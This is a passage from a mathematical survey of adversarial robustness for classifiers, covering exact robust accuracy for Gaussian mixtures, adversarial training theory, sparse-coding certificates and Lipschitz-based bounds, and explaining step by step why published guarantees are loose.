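A trained classifier has to estimate the weights from N examples. The simplest estimate of θ is the average of yx over the training set. Each entry of this average has an error with standard deviation σ/√N, so the average has squared length close to ‖θ‖₂² + nσ²/N, while its inner product with θ is close to ‖θ‖₂². For ‖θ‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, the formula for R(ε) gives the following accuracies in high dimensions.

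| Training examples per dimension | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean known exactly | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 82.6% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 78.5% |
| 0.25 | 92.1% | 66.1% |

Estimation error reduces accuracy much more under attack than on clean inputs. With one example for every four dimensions, clean accuracy falls by less than 6 percentage points and robust accuracy by 18.

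Adversarial training chooses w differently. It minimises the average loss after the worst perturbation of each training example. For a linear score and a loss ℓ that falls as the margin grows, the worst perturbation is known, so the average loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖\*).

The w that minimises this expression usually has no formula, but R(ε) depends on w only through w·θ, ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖\*. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that these three numbers, suitably scaled, approach fixed values when n and N grow together at a fixed ratio. Their main tool, the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, replaces the random N × n matrix of training data with two random vectors. A computer can then find the three limits quickly by optimising over a handful of numbers.

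The theory also gives a critical number of training examples per dimension. Below this number, some linear classifier almost certainly classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation, and above it, almost certainly none does. For ℓ2 attacks and a mean whose length equals the noise level, the formula gives about 3.7 examples per dimension at ε = 0 and about 1.5 when ε is half the mean's length. In 400 dimensions, these are about 1,480 and 600 examples.

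The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the norm and on the amount of data:

| | Below the critical number of examples | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 training | No effect | Clean accuracy rises |
| ℓ∞ training | Clean accuracy falls | Clean accuracy rises, then falls as ε grows |

The first entry arises because gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin when the training set is robustly separable. An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by the same amount for every w of a given length, so that direction does not depend on ε. Training with a larger ε therefore gives the same classifier, and only the attack at test time changes its accuracy.

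Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi checked the predictions by training classifiers with gradient descent in 400 dimensions. They drew each entry of the mean from a Gaussian with variance 1/400 and averaged 100 trials for every plotted point. They describe the ℓ2 results as "a near perfect match" with the predicted curves and the ℓ∞ predictions as very accurate. This is strong evidence that a theory for infinite dimensions also works in moderate dimensions. However, a single trained classifier can deviate further from the curve than these averages do.

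Unlike a guarantee, these predictions specify the accuracy itself, so a clear deviation in either direction would count against them.

### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) bounds the clean accuracy lost by choosing the best classifier for ℓ∞ attacks instead of the best one for clean inputs. When the noise in each entry is equal and independent, the best robust classifier uses the class mean with every entry moved towards zero by ε, and entries smaller than ε set to zero. The thresholding classifier applies the same soft-threshold operation to its coefficients.

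When the classes are equally common, the upper and lower bounds on the loss of clean accuracy both grow as ε². Training for robustness turns the weight vector away from the clean-optimal direction by an angle roughly proportional to ε. Because clean accuracy is at its maximum in that direction, a small turn has no first-order effect, and the loss grows with the square of the angle. If the noise is independent across entries and the nonzero entries of the mean all have the same magnitude, of at least ε, the direction does not change and there is no loss.

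Their plotted example uses a mean of (1.5, 2, 4) and a noise variance of 3 in each entry, with varying class proportions and four attack sizes. The bounds apply when the classes are equally common. At ε = 1, the bounds compare with the exact loss as follows:

| Clean accuracy lost at ℓ∞ size 1 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.019 |
| Exact value | 0.068 |
| Upper bound in terms of Φ | 0.13 |
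| Simplified upper bound | 1.8 |

The upper bound in terms of Φ is about twice the exact value. The simplified version, which replaces the difference between two values of Φ with an exponential expression, is about 27 times the exact value. Both have the correct ε² rate, so a correct rate is little evidence that a bound is numerically useful.

In this example, the robust classifier has 99.61% clean accuracy and 96.8% robust accuracy, compared with 99.68% and 96.4% for the clean-optimal classifier. Both differences are small because the clean-optimal weights already depend mainly on the entry with the largest mean.

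Without attacks, any imbalance in the proportions of the two classes makes the best classifier more accurate. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that, for a large enough ε, a slight imbalance instead makes the best robust classifier less accurate on clean inputs. For their mean of (1.5, 2, 4), their condition gives a threshold of ε = 2.

### A certificate that is exact for some mixtures

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, prove an ℓ2 guarantee for mixtures with any number of classes. Their classifier gives each class a score based on its Gaussian density and its frequency, and predicts the class with the highest score. If all the classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the certified radius is

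m(x) / (2c).

Here m(x) is the gap between the two highest scores, and c is the largest value of ‖Σ⁻¹(θᵢ − θ\*)‖₂, where θ\* is the mean of the predicted class and θᵢ is the mean of any other class. When the covariances differ, the decision boundary can curve towards the input, and a further term reduces the radius.

For two equally common classes with means θ and −θ and unit noise, m(x) = 4|θ·x| and c = 2‖θ‖₂. The certified radius is |θ·x|/‖θ‖₂, which is the exact distance to the boundary, so the certificate has a slack of 1 on every input. Certified accuracy therefore equals robust accuracy. For example, both are 84.1% at ε = 1 when ‖θ‖₂ = 2.

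The paper tests mixtures with means evenly spaced on a circle. It lists 2, 3, 5 and 10 classes and radii of 2, 4 and 6, although the plot captions give the largest radius as 5. The noise variance was 1 in every direction in one set of tests, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the two main directions in the other. The paper reports the results as curves and concludes that its certificate comes close to the accuracy under PGD.

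For two or three classes with equal noise in every direction, the formula predicts such agreement because the certificate is exact. For five classes, the printed formula has a slack of 1.62 on every input, because the nearest boundary is always with a neighbouring class but the formula takes c from a class whose mean is 1.62 times as far away. With ten classes, the slack is 3.24. Computing the ratio of score gap to distance separately for each rival class and taking the smallest would remove this slack. If the paper's code does this, its bound is tighter than the one in the theorem.

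In every setting they tested, Emmanouilidis and colleagues' certificate certified more inputs than an earlier one by Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023). The earlier method chooses a region for each class that contains all but a share δ of that class's inputs. For each class, it then expands the other classes' regions by 2ε and finds the share of the class's inputs that falls inside them. The largest of these shares is γ. A classifier that picks the nearest region has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ.

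With two classes, this sum can count the same inputs twice. For example, with a mean of length 2, σ = 1 and ε = 1, each class's region can be everything at least distance 1 inside its own side of the boundary. The region then misses 15.9% of the class. Expanding the other region by 2 covers those same inputs, so γ is also 15.9% and the guarantee is 68.3%, while the true robust accuracy is 84.1%. The method requires regions of finite volume, but cutting them off far from the data changes almost nothing. Circular regions in two dimensions give a guarantee of at most about 43%. Most of that loss comes from their shape, since a circle omits safe inputs that are far from the boundary.

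### Replacing the attack with the exact worst case

Kumano's study measures robust accuracy for a more complicated model that is still linear in the input under attack. The model is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of items, with simplified "linear" attention. It receives labelled examples from a new Gaussian problem, followed by one unlabelled query x. The examples determine a weight vector w, and the score is w·x. The attacker can change only the query.

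Since w does not depend on the query, the worst ℓ2 perturbation points along −yw, so Kumano uses this exact perturbation in both training and testing instead of FGSM or PGD. The main experiment has 100 dimensions and a stated ε of 0.08, but the study multiplies ε by the square root of the dimension, so the actual ℓ2 size is 0.8. The study tests each model on 40,000 new problems with 200 queries each.

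The table gives average accuracies over five runs for ten-layer models trained on 1,000 problems.

| Labelled examples | Standard training, clean | Standard training, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

With more training examples, the standard model becomes more accurate on clean queries but, on average, less accurate under attack. This is probably because it learns to rely on precise features with small means, as in the two-feature example above. Its robust accuracy varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at 1,000 examples, so the individual averages are uncertain. The adversarially trained model's standard deviation is only 0.1 points.

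With 40,000 training problems and 100,000 labelled examples, the ten-layer adversarially trained model essentially reached the lowest robust error possible for any classifier. Kumano also proves an upper bound on the excess over this minimum, of order 1/√T + 1/N for T training problems and N labelled examples. The bound implies that the excess error vanishes as T and N grow, but its constants are unspecified, so it cannot be compared numerically with the measured error.

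### Which step fails for nonlinear classifiers

The exact formula requires a linear score, so that the worst perturbation lowers the margin of every input by the same known amount. It also requires a data model, such as a Gaussian mixture, so that the margins have a known distribution.

If the score is linear but there is no model of the data, the distance formula still gives the exact size of perturbation that each test input tolerates.

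With most nonlinear classifiers, the amount by which the worst perturbation lowers the margin varies between inputs. A few nonlinear boundaries still have a simple distance formula. If a classifier separates two classes by whether ‖x‖₂ exceeds r, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is |‖x‖₂ − r|, and its distribution on Gaussian data is known. A deep network has no such formula, and knowing the exact distribution of the data does not help calculate the distance.

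Kumano had the same difficulty after replacing linear attention with the usual softmax attention, which makes the score nonlinear in the query. On features extracted from Tiny ImageNet photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under two gradient-based attacks from 27.6% to 52.8%, but both figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

The theory of adversarial training also fails for networks. For a linear score, the worst-case loss has a formula and is convex in w, as the minimax theorem requires. For a network, each training step searches for the worst perturbation but may not find it, and the loss is not convex in the weights.

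Emmanouilidis and colleagues apply their certificate to photographs by first passing each image through a pretrained network whose outputs roughly follow a Gaussian mixture. The certificate covers changes in the network's output, so a guarantee for the image also requires a bound on how much the network can magnify a small change. Because the outputs don't follow the mixture exactly, certified accuracy can be lower than the mixture predicts. The loss is up to √(κ/2) if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs' distribution and the mixture, a measure of how much the two differ, is at most κ. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points.

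## Why the sparse-signal guarantees are loose, step by step

The formula for Gaussian data gives robust accuracy exactly because every step in its derivation is an equality. The noise thresholds for sparse signals come from a chain of inequalities, so a threshold is exact only if some signal makes them all equalities at once. Romano and colleagues attribute the looseness of their bounds to worst-case assumptions, but they don't calculate how much each assumption loosens them. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from their formulas, using the synthetic experiment's settings.

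### When each inequality is an equality

The proof for the thresholding classifier contains the following steps.

| Step in the proof | Equality requires |
|---|---|
| Use the smallest margin for every signal | The signal's score is exactly 1 or −1 |
| Multiply the coefficient error by the full length of w | w is zero on every absent atom, and the errors are proportional to the weights |
| Multiply the largest coefficient error by √k | All k errors are equally large |
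| Let the attack change every active inner product by ε | The perturbation is parallel to every active atom |
| Assume the largest possible interference | All the atoms involved have correlation μ, the interfering coefficients are all 2, and the signs agree |
| Subtract the largest possible effect of shrinkage from the margin | The weights on the active atoms are equal in size, and shrinking each coefficient lowers the score |

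No perturbation can be parallel to two different atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular and the attacker spreads a perturbation of length ε evenly over four of them, each inner product changes by ε/2. The four changes together have an ℓ2 norm of ε, but the proof allows for 2ε. Correlation between atoms can raise the norm to at most √(1 + 3μ)·ε, which is 1.05ε at the highest coherence the thresholding guarantee can cover.

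The full length of w is usually far too large a multiplier. Once the classifier has found the right atoms, all the error lies on them, so only w_A, the part of w on the active atoms, affects the score. With 40 atoms and evenly spread weights, w_A has length 0.32. The selection of signals also limits how short w_A can be. A score is at most the length of w_A times the length of Γ, and no Γ in the experiment is longer than 4, so every surviving signal has a w_A of length at least 0.25. This step therefore overstates the score error by at most a factor of four.

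The proof allows for more shrinkage than can occur near the margin. The soft threshold reduces each active coefficient by β, so the proof subtracts 2β from the margin. The score falls by 2β only if all four weights are ½ in absolute value and match the signs of their coefficients. But every active coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value, so such a signal has a score of at least 2, far from the margin. When the coefficients are all equal, shrinkage multiplies the score by a positive constant, which can't change the label.

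Among signals with a score of exactly 1, shrinkage can remove at most 1.32β. This maximum occurs when three coefficients of 1 have weights of 0.55 and one coefficient of −2 has a weight of 0.32. The conditions in the table therefore cannot all hold at once, so no signal in the experiment can reach the guarantee exactly.

### One signal, with perpendicular atoms

Perpendicular atoms don't interfere with each other, so an example with them shows how the losses combine. It reuses the signal that showed how gradient attacks fail, with four of 40 atoms active, coefficients of 1.5, active weights of 0.2 and absent weights of about 0.153. This time β is 0.25, which gives the thresholding classifier its largest guarantee, also 0.25. Soft thresholding lowers the score from 1.2 to 1.

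To find the smallest perturbation that really changes the label, suppose the attacker lowers each active inner product by a and pushes m of the absent ones down to −(0.25 + t). The soft threshold removes the 0.25, so the score is

0.8(1.25 − a) − 0.153·m·t.

The perturbation has length √(4a² + m(0.25 + t)²). Minimising this length while holding the score at zero gives

ε(m) = (1 + 0.0382m) / √(0.16 + 0.0233m).

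| Absent atoms used, m | Perturbation size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.29 |
| 12 | 2.20 |
| 13 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 2.23 |
| 36 | 2.37 |

The best attack uses 12 absent atoms, though using 13 takes a perturbation of almost the same length. Each absent atom lets the attacker change the score more, but the soft threshold removes the first 0.25 of movement along it. At the optimum, the attacker lowers the active inner products by 0.66 and pushes the absent ones to −0.51, of which about half counts toward the score. A perturbation slightly longer than 2.20 in this direction changes the label, so the slack is 2.20/0.25, or about 8.8.

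Replacing one worst-case value at a time splits this factor.

| Change to the calculation | Perturbation size | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee as proved | 0.25 | |
| Use the signal's own score of 1.2 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Replace the length of w by that of w_A, which is 0.4 | 1.25 | 3.6 |
| Limit the attack's combined effect on the four coefficients to ε | 2.50 | 2 |
| Let the attack use absent atoms | 2.20 | 0.88 |

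Most of the slack comes from using the full length of w. The last factor is below 1 because the rows above it are for a weaker attacker, who can change only the active coefficients. Those rows are not guarantees, since the proof rules out absent atoms only up to ε = β = 0.25. The split depends on the order of the changes. If the length of w_A is substituted first, that change accounts for a factor of 4 and the signal's own score for 1.25. The bound on the effect of shrinkage is exact once w_A replaces w, because the four weights are equal and match the signs of the coefficients, so shrinkage has no row.

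For basis pursuit with its penalty fixed at 4/15, the same signal changes label at a perturbation of 2.22, while the guarantee covers perturbations only up to 0.067, so the slack is a factor of 33. This is larger than 8.8 mostly because the constant in the proof is 7.5 instead of 2.

### Comparing the estimates before and after the attack

Both corollaries bound the distance between the estimate and the true Γ. But if the classifier labels the clean signal correctly, it is enough to bound how far the attack can move the estimate. Shrinkage affects the estimate both before and after the attack, so most of it cancels in the difference between the two.

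When the atoms are perpendicular, multiplying a perturbation by Dᵀ cannot make it longer. Soft thresholding never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the distance between two vectors. The estimate therefore moves by at most ε and the score by at most ε‖w‖₂ = ε. Since the example signal has a score of 1 after soft thresholding, it keeps its label for every ε below 1. This is four times the guarantee of Corollary 1, and the proof does not require the classifier to exclude atoms absent from the signal.

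The same argument gives a better noise threshold. With β = 0.25, every signal in the model has a score of at least 1 − 1.32 × 0.25 = 0.67 after shrinkage, so 0.67 is a valid threshold. No larger threshold holds for every w, because the extreme signal described above changes label under noise of exactly that size. The factor of 8.8 can therefore also be split into factors of 2.7 and 3.3. The 2.7 comes from the proof of Corollary 1, which gives a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.67. The 3.3 arises because the example signal is more robust than the most fragile signal in the model, and no proof of a single noise threshold could remove it.

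For other dictionaries, Dᵀ can stretch a perturbation by at most ‖D‖, the largest singular value of D. At the Welch minimum for 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, ‖D‖ is √1.5, or 1.22. If the thresholding classifier gives a clean signal the right label with a score of 0.5, no perturbation smaller than 0.41 can change that label. Corollary 1 guarantees nothing for that dictionary, because its proof requires thresholding to recover Γ accurately, which is harder than keeping the label unchanged. However, the bound based on ‖D‖ certifies only one input at a time, and only if the classifier labels it correctly before the attack.

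### Correlated atoms: every signal or most signals

Interference between atoms is the only source of looseness that does not appear when the atoms are perpendicular. The earlier dictionary of 40 atoms, made by adding noise a tenth as long as an atom to perpendicular vectors, has a coherence μ of about 0.05. That is the largest of its 780 correlations, and a typical one is only 0.014. The proof allows for interference of up to 8μ = 0.4 on an absent atom. For a random signal the typical value is about 0.04, and the largest among the 36 absent atoms is about 0.1. The thresholding guarantee has already vanished at this coherence, although the classifier is very similar to the one with perpendicular atoms.

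If k atoms interfere and all their contributions have the same sign, their total interference grows like kμ, so a guarantee that covers every signal can allow only about 1/μ nonzeros. When atoms outnumber dimensions by a fixed ratio, the coherence μ is at least of order 1/√n, which limits the number of nonzeros to about √n. If the signs are random, the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows like √k·μ. The number of nonzeros can then rise to the order of 1/μ², apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the dimension n when the dictionary's coherence is near its minimum.

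Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, prove a result of this kind for the thresholding algorithm. They replace the sum of an atom's correlations with k others by the square root of the sum of their squares. *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) makes the corresponding change for ℓ1 minimisation when several signals share the same atoms. The classical condition bounds the ℓ1 norm of a vector of correlations, while the average-case condition bounds its ℓ2 norm, which can be up to √k times smaller. Schnass, Vandergheynst and colleagues, in *Average case analysis of multichannel sparse approximations using p-thresholding*, apply both analyses to one algorithm and find that the average case puts much weaker conditions on the dictionary. Golbabaee and Vandergheynst, in *Average Case Analysis of Sparse Recovery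 with Thresholding*, make the coefficients' sizes random and use the average correlation instead of the largest, which addresses the difference between 0.014 and 0.05 in the example.

Candès and Plan (2009), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, analyse the least-squares problem with an ℓ1 penalty that the basis-pursuit classifier solves. They assume that every set of k atoms is equally likely and that the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. They make no assumption about the size of the coefficients when bounding the error in the reconstructed signal. If the coherence is below a constant divided by log m, where m is the number of atoms, the method works for most signals with up to

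k ≤ c·m / (‖D‖² log m)

nonzeros, where c is an unspecified constant. For a random Gaussian dictionary in n dimensions, this is of order n/log m.

Candès and Plan also show why such a result cannot cover every signal. Their dictionary combines 256 spikes, each nonzero at one point in time, with 255 sinusoids, and has a coherence of 0.088. The condition in Corollary 2 permits four nonzeros at that coherence. A constant signal of height 1 is a combination of only 24 atoms, but the absolute values of their coefficients add up to about 430. The penalised minimisation uses all 256 spikes instead, because the absolute values of their coefficients add up to 256 and the penalty is therefore smaller. Guarantees for every signal can't allow many more than √n nonzeros in such a dictionary, even with a better proof.

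#### Random signals with a worst-case attack

An attacker can choose δ but not Γ, so only the part of an average-case theorem that concerns the signal applies to adversarial robustness. *Performance Guarantees of the Thresholding Algorithm for the Co-Sparse Analysis Model* (2012) calls its condition for adversarial noise "very pessimistic" and obtains a better one by assuming random noise. That assumption is reasonable for measurement error but does not help against an attack.

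Candès and Plan assume Gaussian noise, but two of their conditions depend only on the signal. One requires the active atoms to be close to perpendicular. The other limits a certain sum of correlations, weighted by the signs of the coefficients, to at most ¼ for every absent atom. If both hold, an absent atom's inner product with the unexplained part of the signal is at most ε plus a quarter of the penalty under any attack. A penalty above 4ε/3 therefore keeps absent atoms out, provided the coefficients are large enough to keep their signs. Under Corollary 2's coherence condition, the same sum can reach ½, so the penalty has to exceed 2ε.

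On synthetic data, an experimenter knows the active atoms and the signs, so they can check both conditions for each signal. They can then report the share of signals that have a guarantee, instead of one threshold for all signals.

Random signs help little when a signal has only four nonzeros. In a dictionary of 150 atoms at the Welch minimum, every correlation has absolute value 0.058. Four random signs all agree with probability 1/8, so about 18 of the 146 absent atoms receive fully aligned interference. With 16 nonzeros, the probability falls to 1 in 32,768.

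The constants in average-case theorems can also make them useless at this scale. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) bounds, with explicit constants, the probability that a randomly chosen set of atoms is far from perpendicular. The measure is the norm of the matrix of their inner products minus the identity, which is zero for perpendicular atoms. For 150 atoms at the Welch minimum and an expected four active atoms, the upper bound on the probability that this norm exceeds ½ is about 6,800, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Coherence alone shows that the norm never exceeds 3μ = 0.17 for any four atoms. With the same ratio of atoms to dimensions, the average-case bound falls below 1% only at about 17,000 dimensions.

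Schnass's theorem addresses dictionaries in which some atoms are almost parallel, such as wavelet dictionaries. Even a random set of atoms from such a dictionary usually contains an almost parallel pair, so results for "most" signals fail, as do results for "all" signals. Schnass discards sets containing a pair that is too highly correlated and proves that the remaining sets are well behaved up to an expected size of order n/log m.

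Candès and Plan also assume that every set of active atoms is equally likely, but with 150 atoms the selection of signals favours atoms with large weights. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extends the theory to two kinds of non-uniform selection. It builds on work by Tropp, who showed that most sets of atoms in a reasonable dictionary nearly preserve lengths.

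### Errors that multiply from layer to layer

Romano and colleagues also prove guarantees for classifiers with K layers. In their multi-layer model, the coefficients of one layer are a sparse signal in the next dictionary, so x = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂ and so on. A linear classifier then acts on Γ_K. Theorem 12 covers layered thresholding, which has the form of an ordinary feed-forward network, and Theorem 13 covers layered basis pursuit. Each proof treats the largest possible error of one layer as the adversarial noise for the next.

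For basis pursuit, the error bound grows by a factor of 7.5√k per layer, where k is the number of nonzeros in the layer. (In the convolutional version, k counts nonzeros within a patch, except in the last step, which uses all the nonzeros in Γ_K and therefore becomes stricter for larger images.) With four nonzeros the factor is 15. For thresholding, the recursion is

εᵢ = √k (εᵢ₋₁ + (k − 1)μΓmax + βᵢ),

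and βᵢ must exceed kμΓmax + εᵢ₋₁. With perpendicular atoms, the error bound therefore grows by a factor of at least 2√k, or 4, per layer. When atoms are correlated, each layer also adds interference that is present even without an attack.

The table assumes that every layer has the same coherence and four nonzero coefficients with magnitudes between 1 and 2, and that the final margin is 1. This is a simplification, because each layer's coefficients determine those of the layer before it.

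| Layers | Basis pursuit, noise threshold | Thresholding, perpendicular atoms | Thresholding, highest coherence with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.0044 | 0.063 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.0017 |

The basis-pursuit column uses the error entering the last layer, as the proof of Theorem 12 does. Theorem 13 in the preprint instead multiplies the error leaving the last layer by another 7.5√k, which counts that layer twice. With one layer, this lowers the threshold from 0.067 to 0.0044, so the printed condition is still valid but 15 times stricter than necessary.

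The thresholds would be exact only if the error leaving each layer were the most damaging input for the next one. The attacker chooses only the original perturbation and cannot separately control the later errors. With perpendicular atoms, neither Dᵢᵀ nor the soft threshold can increase the distance between two vectors, so the final score moves by at most ε‖w‖₂ at any depth. The factors of 4 and 15 per layer come entirely from applying the one-layer proof again at each layer. Every added layer still shrinks the coefficients, which can lower the clean score.

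With other dictionaries, the change in the final score of layered thresholding is at most ε‖w‖₂ times the product of the norms ‖Dᵢ‖. For three layers with norms of 1.22, that product would be 1.8. Romano and colleagues note that Parseval networks, whose training pushes the weight matrices towards a norm of 1, are more robust in practice. They attribute this to lower coherence, but the norm explains it more directly. They also mention a method that projects the input onto the whole multi-layer model and whose error bound doesn't accumulate across layers.

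No synthetic test has compared the paper's multi-layer thresholds with an attack. Romano and colleagues restricted their synthetic experiment to one layer because signals from the multi-layer model are much harder to generate. Their networks for photographs have several layers, but the constants in the theorems are unknown for photographs.

### Measuring stability on each input

The encoder gap of Sulam and colleagues measures how far all but s atoms are from entering the basis-pursuit estimate, and this measurement replaces several worst-case assumptions. A signal with a large gap has a stable set of active atoms, even if the dictionary does not satisfy the coherence condition.

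Their certificate rests on a lemma about the estimates before and after an attack. If the gap exceeds 2ε, the two estimates differ by at most

ε / √(1 − η_s),

where η_s measures how much D can distort the squared length of a vector with s nonzeros. The argument has three parts:

1. The signal DΓ̂ that the classifier reconstructs moves by at most ε when the input moves by ε.
2. The atoms far from entering the estimate therefore stay out, so both estimates use only the same s atoms.
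3. On those atoms, D shortens a vector by a factor of at least √(1 − η_s), which converts the bound on the reconstructed signal into a bound on the coefficients.

Because the lemma does not involve the true Γ, shrinkage no longer counts as error, and the factor √k disappears. The margin is now the classifier's score on the clean input, so it also reflects the effect of shrinkage on that signal.

With perpendicular atoms, the gap of every clean signal equals the penalty. At a penalty of 0.55, the certificate guarantees every signal in the model a radius of at least 0.27, four times the 0.067 from Corollary 2. For four nonzeros, Corollary 2 allows a coherence of at most 1/11, and at that coherence the same calculation gives a radius of only about 0.08. Using the measured gap therefore improves the guarantee most when the dictionary is much better than the worst case.

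For the example signal with a penalty of 0.25, the certified radius is 0.125, half of what Corollary 1 guarantees, and the slack is about 18. The margin alone would allow a radius of 1, so the limit comes from the requirement that the gap exceed 2ε.

This requirement is twice as strict as it needs to be. The part of the signal that basis pursuit leaves unexplained is the nearest point to x in the convex set of vectors whose inner products with all atoms are at most the penalty in absolute value. Replacing two inputs with their nearest points in a convex set never moves them further apart. An attack of size ε therefore changes the unexplained part, and its inner product with any atom, by at most ε, so a gap above ε is enough. With this change, the example signal has a radius of 0.25, and the largest possible radius for any input rises from half the penalty to the full penalty.

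#### The synthetic tests

To show how the encoder gap behaves, Sulam and colleagues generated signals with 15 nonzeros from a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and added Gaussian noise. The gap grew with the penalty and with s. Corollary 2 gives no guarantee for these signals, because they have far more nonzeros than its coherence condition allows. By the Welch bound, the coherence of such a dictionary is at least 0.041, so the condition can allow at most eight nonzeros. It allows six at 0.054, the coherence they report for the dictionary in their attack test. The encoder gap can still provide a guarantee for these signals.

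The paper also derives a lower bound on the gap for sparse signals that satisfy the condition. With noise of size ν, the printed bound is the penalty minus 7.5μν. The derivation wrongly limits the interference from k coefficient errors, which can be k times as large as the formula allows. For noiseless signals, a corrected calculation still gives a positive gap of at least half the penalty. The certificate uses the measured gap, so it does not depend on this formula.

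The guarantee line in the PGD test is loose partly because it is set at the smallest certified radius of any signal. The margin cut-off was only 0.05, and Sulam and colleagues drew w from the 120-dimensional unit ball, so its length was almost certainly close to 1. A single signal near the cut-off therefore keeps the line at about 0.05 or below, even if all the others tolerate much larger perturbations.

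Two other sources of slack remain in each signal's certificate. One is that the certificate uses the full length of w, although only s atoms can enter either estimate. If the weights are evenly spread over 120 atoms and s is 20, the part of w on those 20 atoms is 0.41 times as long as w, and using it would multiply the margin term by 2.4. The experimenter knows which atoms they are, so this correction takes almost no computation.

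The certificate also bounds η_s by adding up the largest correlations. For s = 15 and μ = 0.054, the simplest version of this bound is √(1 − 14μ) = 0.49. If the dictionary is close to the Welch minimum and the atoms behave like a random selection, a standard random-matrix estimate of the smallest singular value for one particular set of 15 atoms is about 0.82. Computing η_s over all sets of s atoms is intractable, but the certificate requires only the smallest singular value for the set in use, which standard software computes immediately. Using that value and the weaker condition on the gap would tighten every term in the certificate without adding an assumption about the data.

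#### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Because the gap does not require a known model, Sulam and colleagues could also apply the certificate to MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained two classifiers with 256 atoms, one with a penalty of 0.2 and one with 0.3, and calculated certified accuracy on 200 test images. They compared the results with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often each label occurs.

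They describe the two methods' certified accuracies as comparable. The encoder-gap certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, whereas the smoothing guarantee requires many noisy copies of each image and has a 0.01% chance of being wrong. Smoothing also changes the classifier, so a difference between the curves can come from the robustness of the classifiers as well as the tightness of the certificates. With 200 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either way.

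The higher penalty raises the cap on the certified radius from 0.1 to 0.15. The weaker condition on the gap would double both caps and might change which penalty best balances radius and clean accuracy. The MNIST plots have no curve for accuracy under attack, so they don't show how much slack remains. Sulam and colleagues expect the certificate to be harder to use with convolutional dictionaries, because overlapping shifted copies of an atom are often highly correlated, and they suggest measuring the gap within local patches instead.

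## Why certificates for trained networks are loose

Certificates for trained networks, much like the proofs for sparse signals, are loose because they take the worst case of each quantity separately, although no attacker can reach all the worst cases at once. A trained network's weights are known exactly, but its m ReLU neurons (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can switch on and off in up to 2^m combinations, too many to check one by one. Researchers therefore bound the network's sensitivity, bound the range of its outputs, or replace the network with a noisier classifier that is easier to analyse.

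### Multiplying the norms of layers

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible ratio of the length of a change in its output to the length of the change in its input. A change of length t in the output can alter the difference between two class scores by at most √2·t. If the highest score exceeds the next one by g, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than g/(√2·L) can change the predicted label.

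The usual upper bound on L is the product of the layers' own constants, as Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, explain. For a matrix, the constant is its norm (the largest singular value). The product is exact only if some input change is stretched the most by every layer in turn, which is rare. For example, take two layers with the matrices

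W₁ = [3 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 0 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each has a norm of 3, so the product is 9. But W₁ stretches the first entry and W₂ the second. With a ReLU between them, the network computes 3·ReLU(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 3.

At x = (2, 1) the two scores are 6 and 3, and the nearest point where they are equal is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 0.71. The true Lipschitz constant, L = 3, gives a certified radius equal to that distance, whereas the product of the layers' constants gives 0.24. If three such pairs of layers are stacked, the true constant is 27 and the product is 729, so the overestimate grows from a factor of 3 to a factor of 27.

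Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) add in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that quickly computed bounds, such as the product of the layers' constants, can be arbitrarily loose. Even the exact constant describes the network only where it is steepest, which may be far from the input of interest.

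In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) multiply each image by a projection matrix W and classify the result. If the score is linear with weights u, the exact ℓ2 radius is the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₂. If a small network computes the scores, they can only bound the radius, using the product of the network's Lipschitz constant and the norm of W. They argue that a sparse W makes this product smaller. But under the constraints they state, an ordinary projection has a norm of exactly 1 and a sparse one has a norm of at least 1, so sparsity cannot improve the ℓ2 bound. Sparse projections still did better under their attacks, so the norm of W explains the ℓ2 results poorly.

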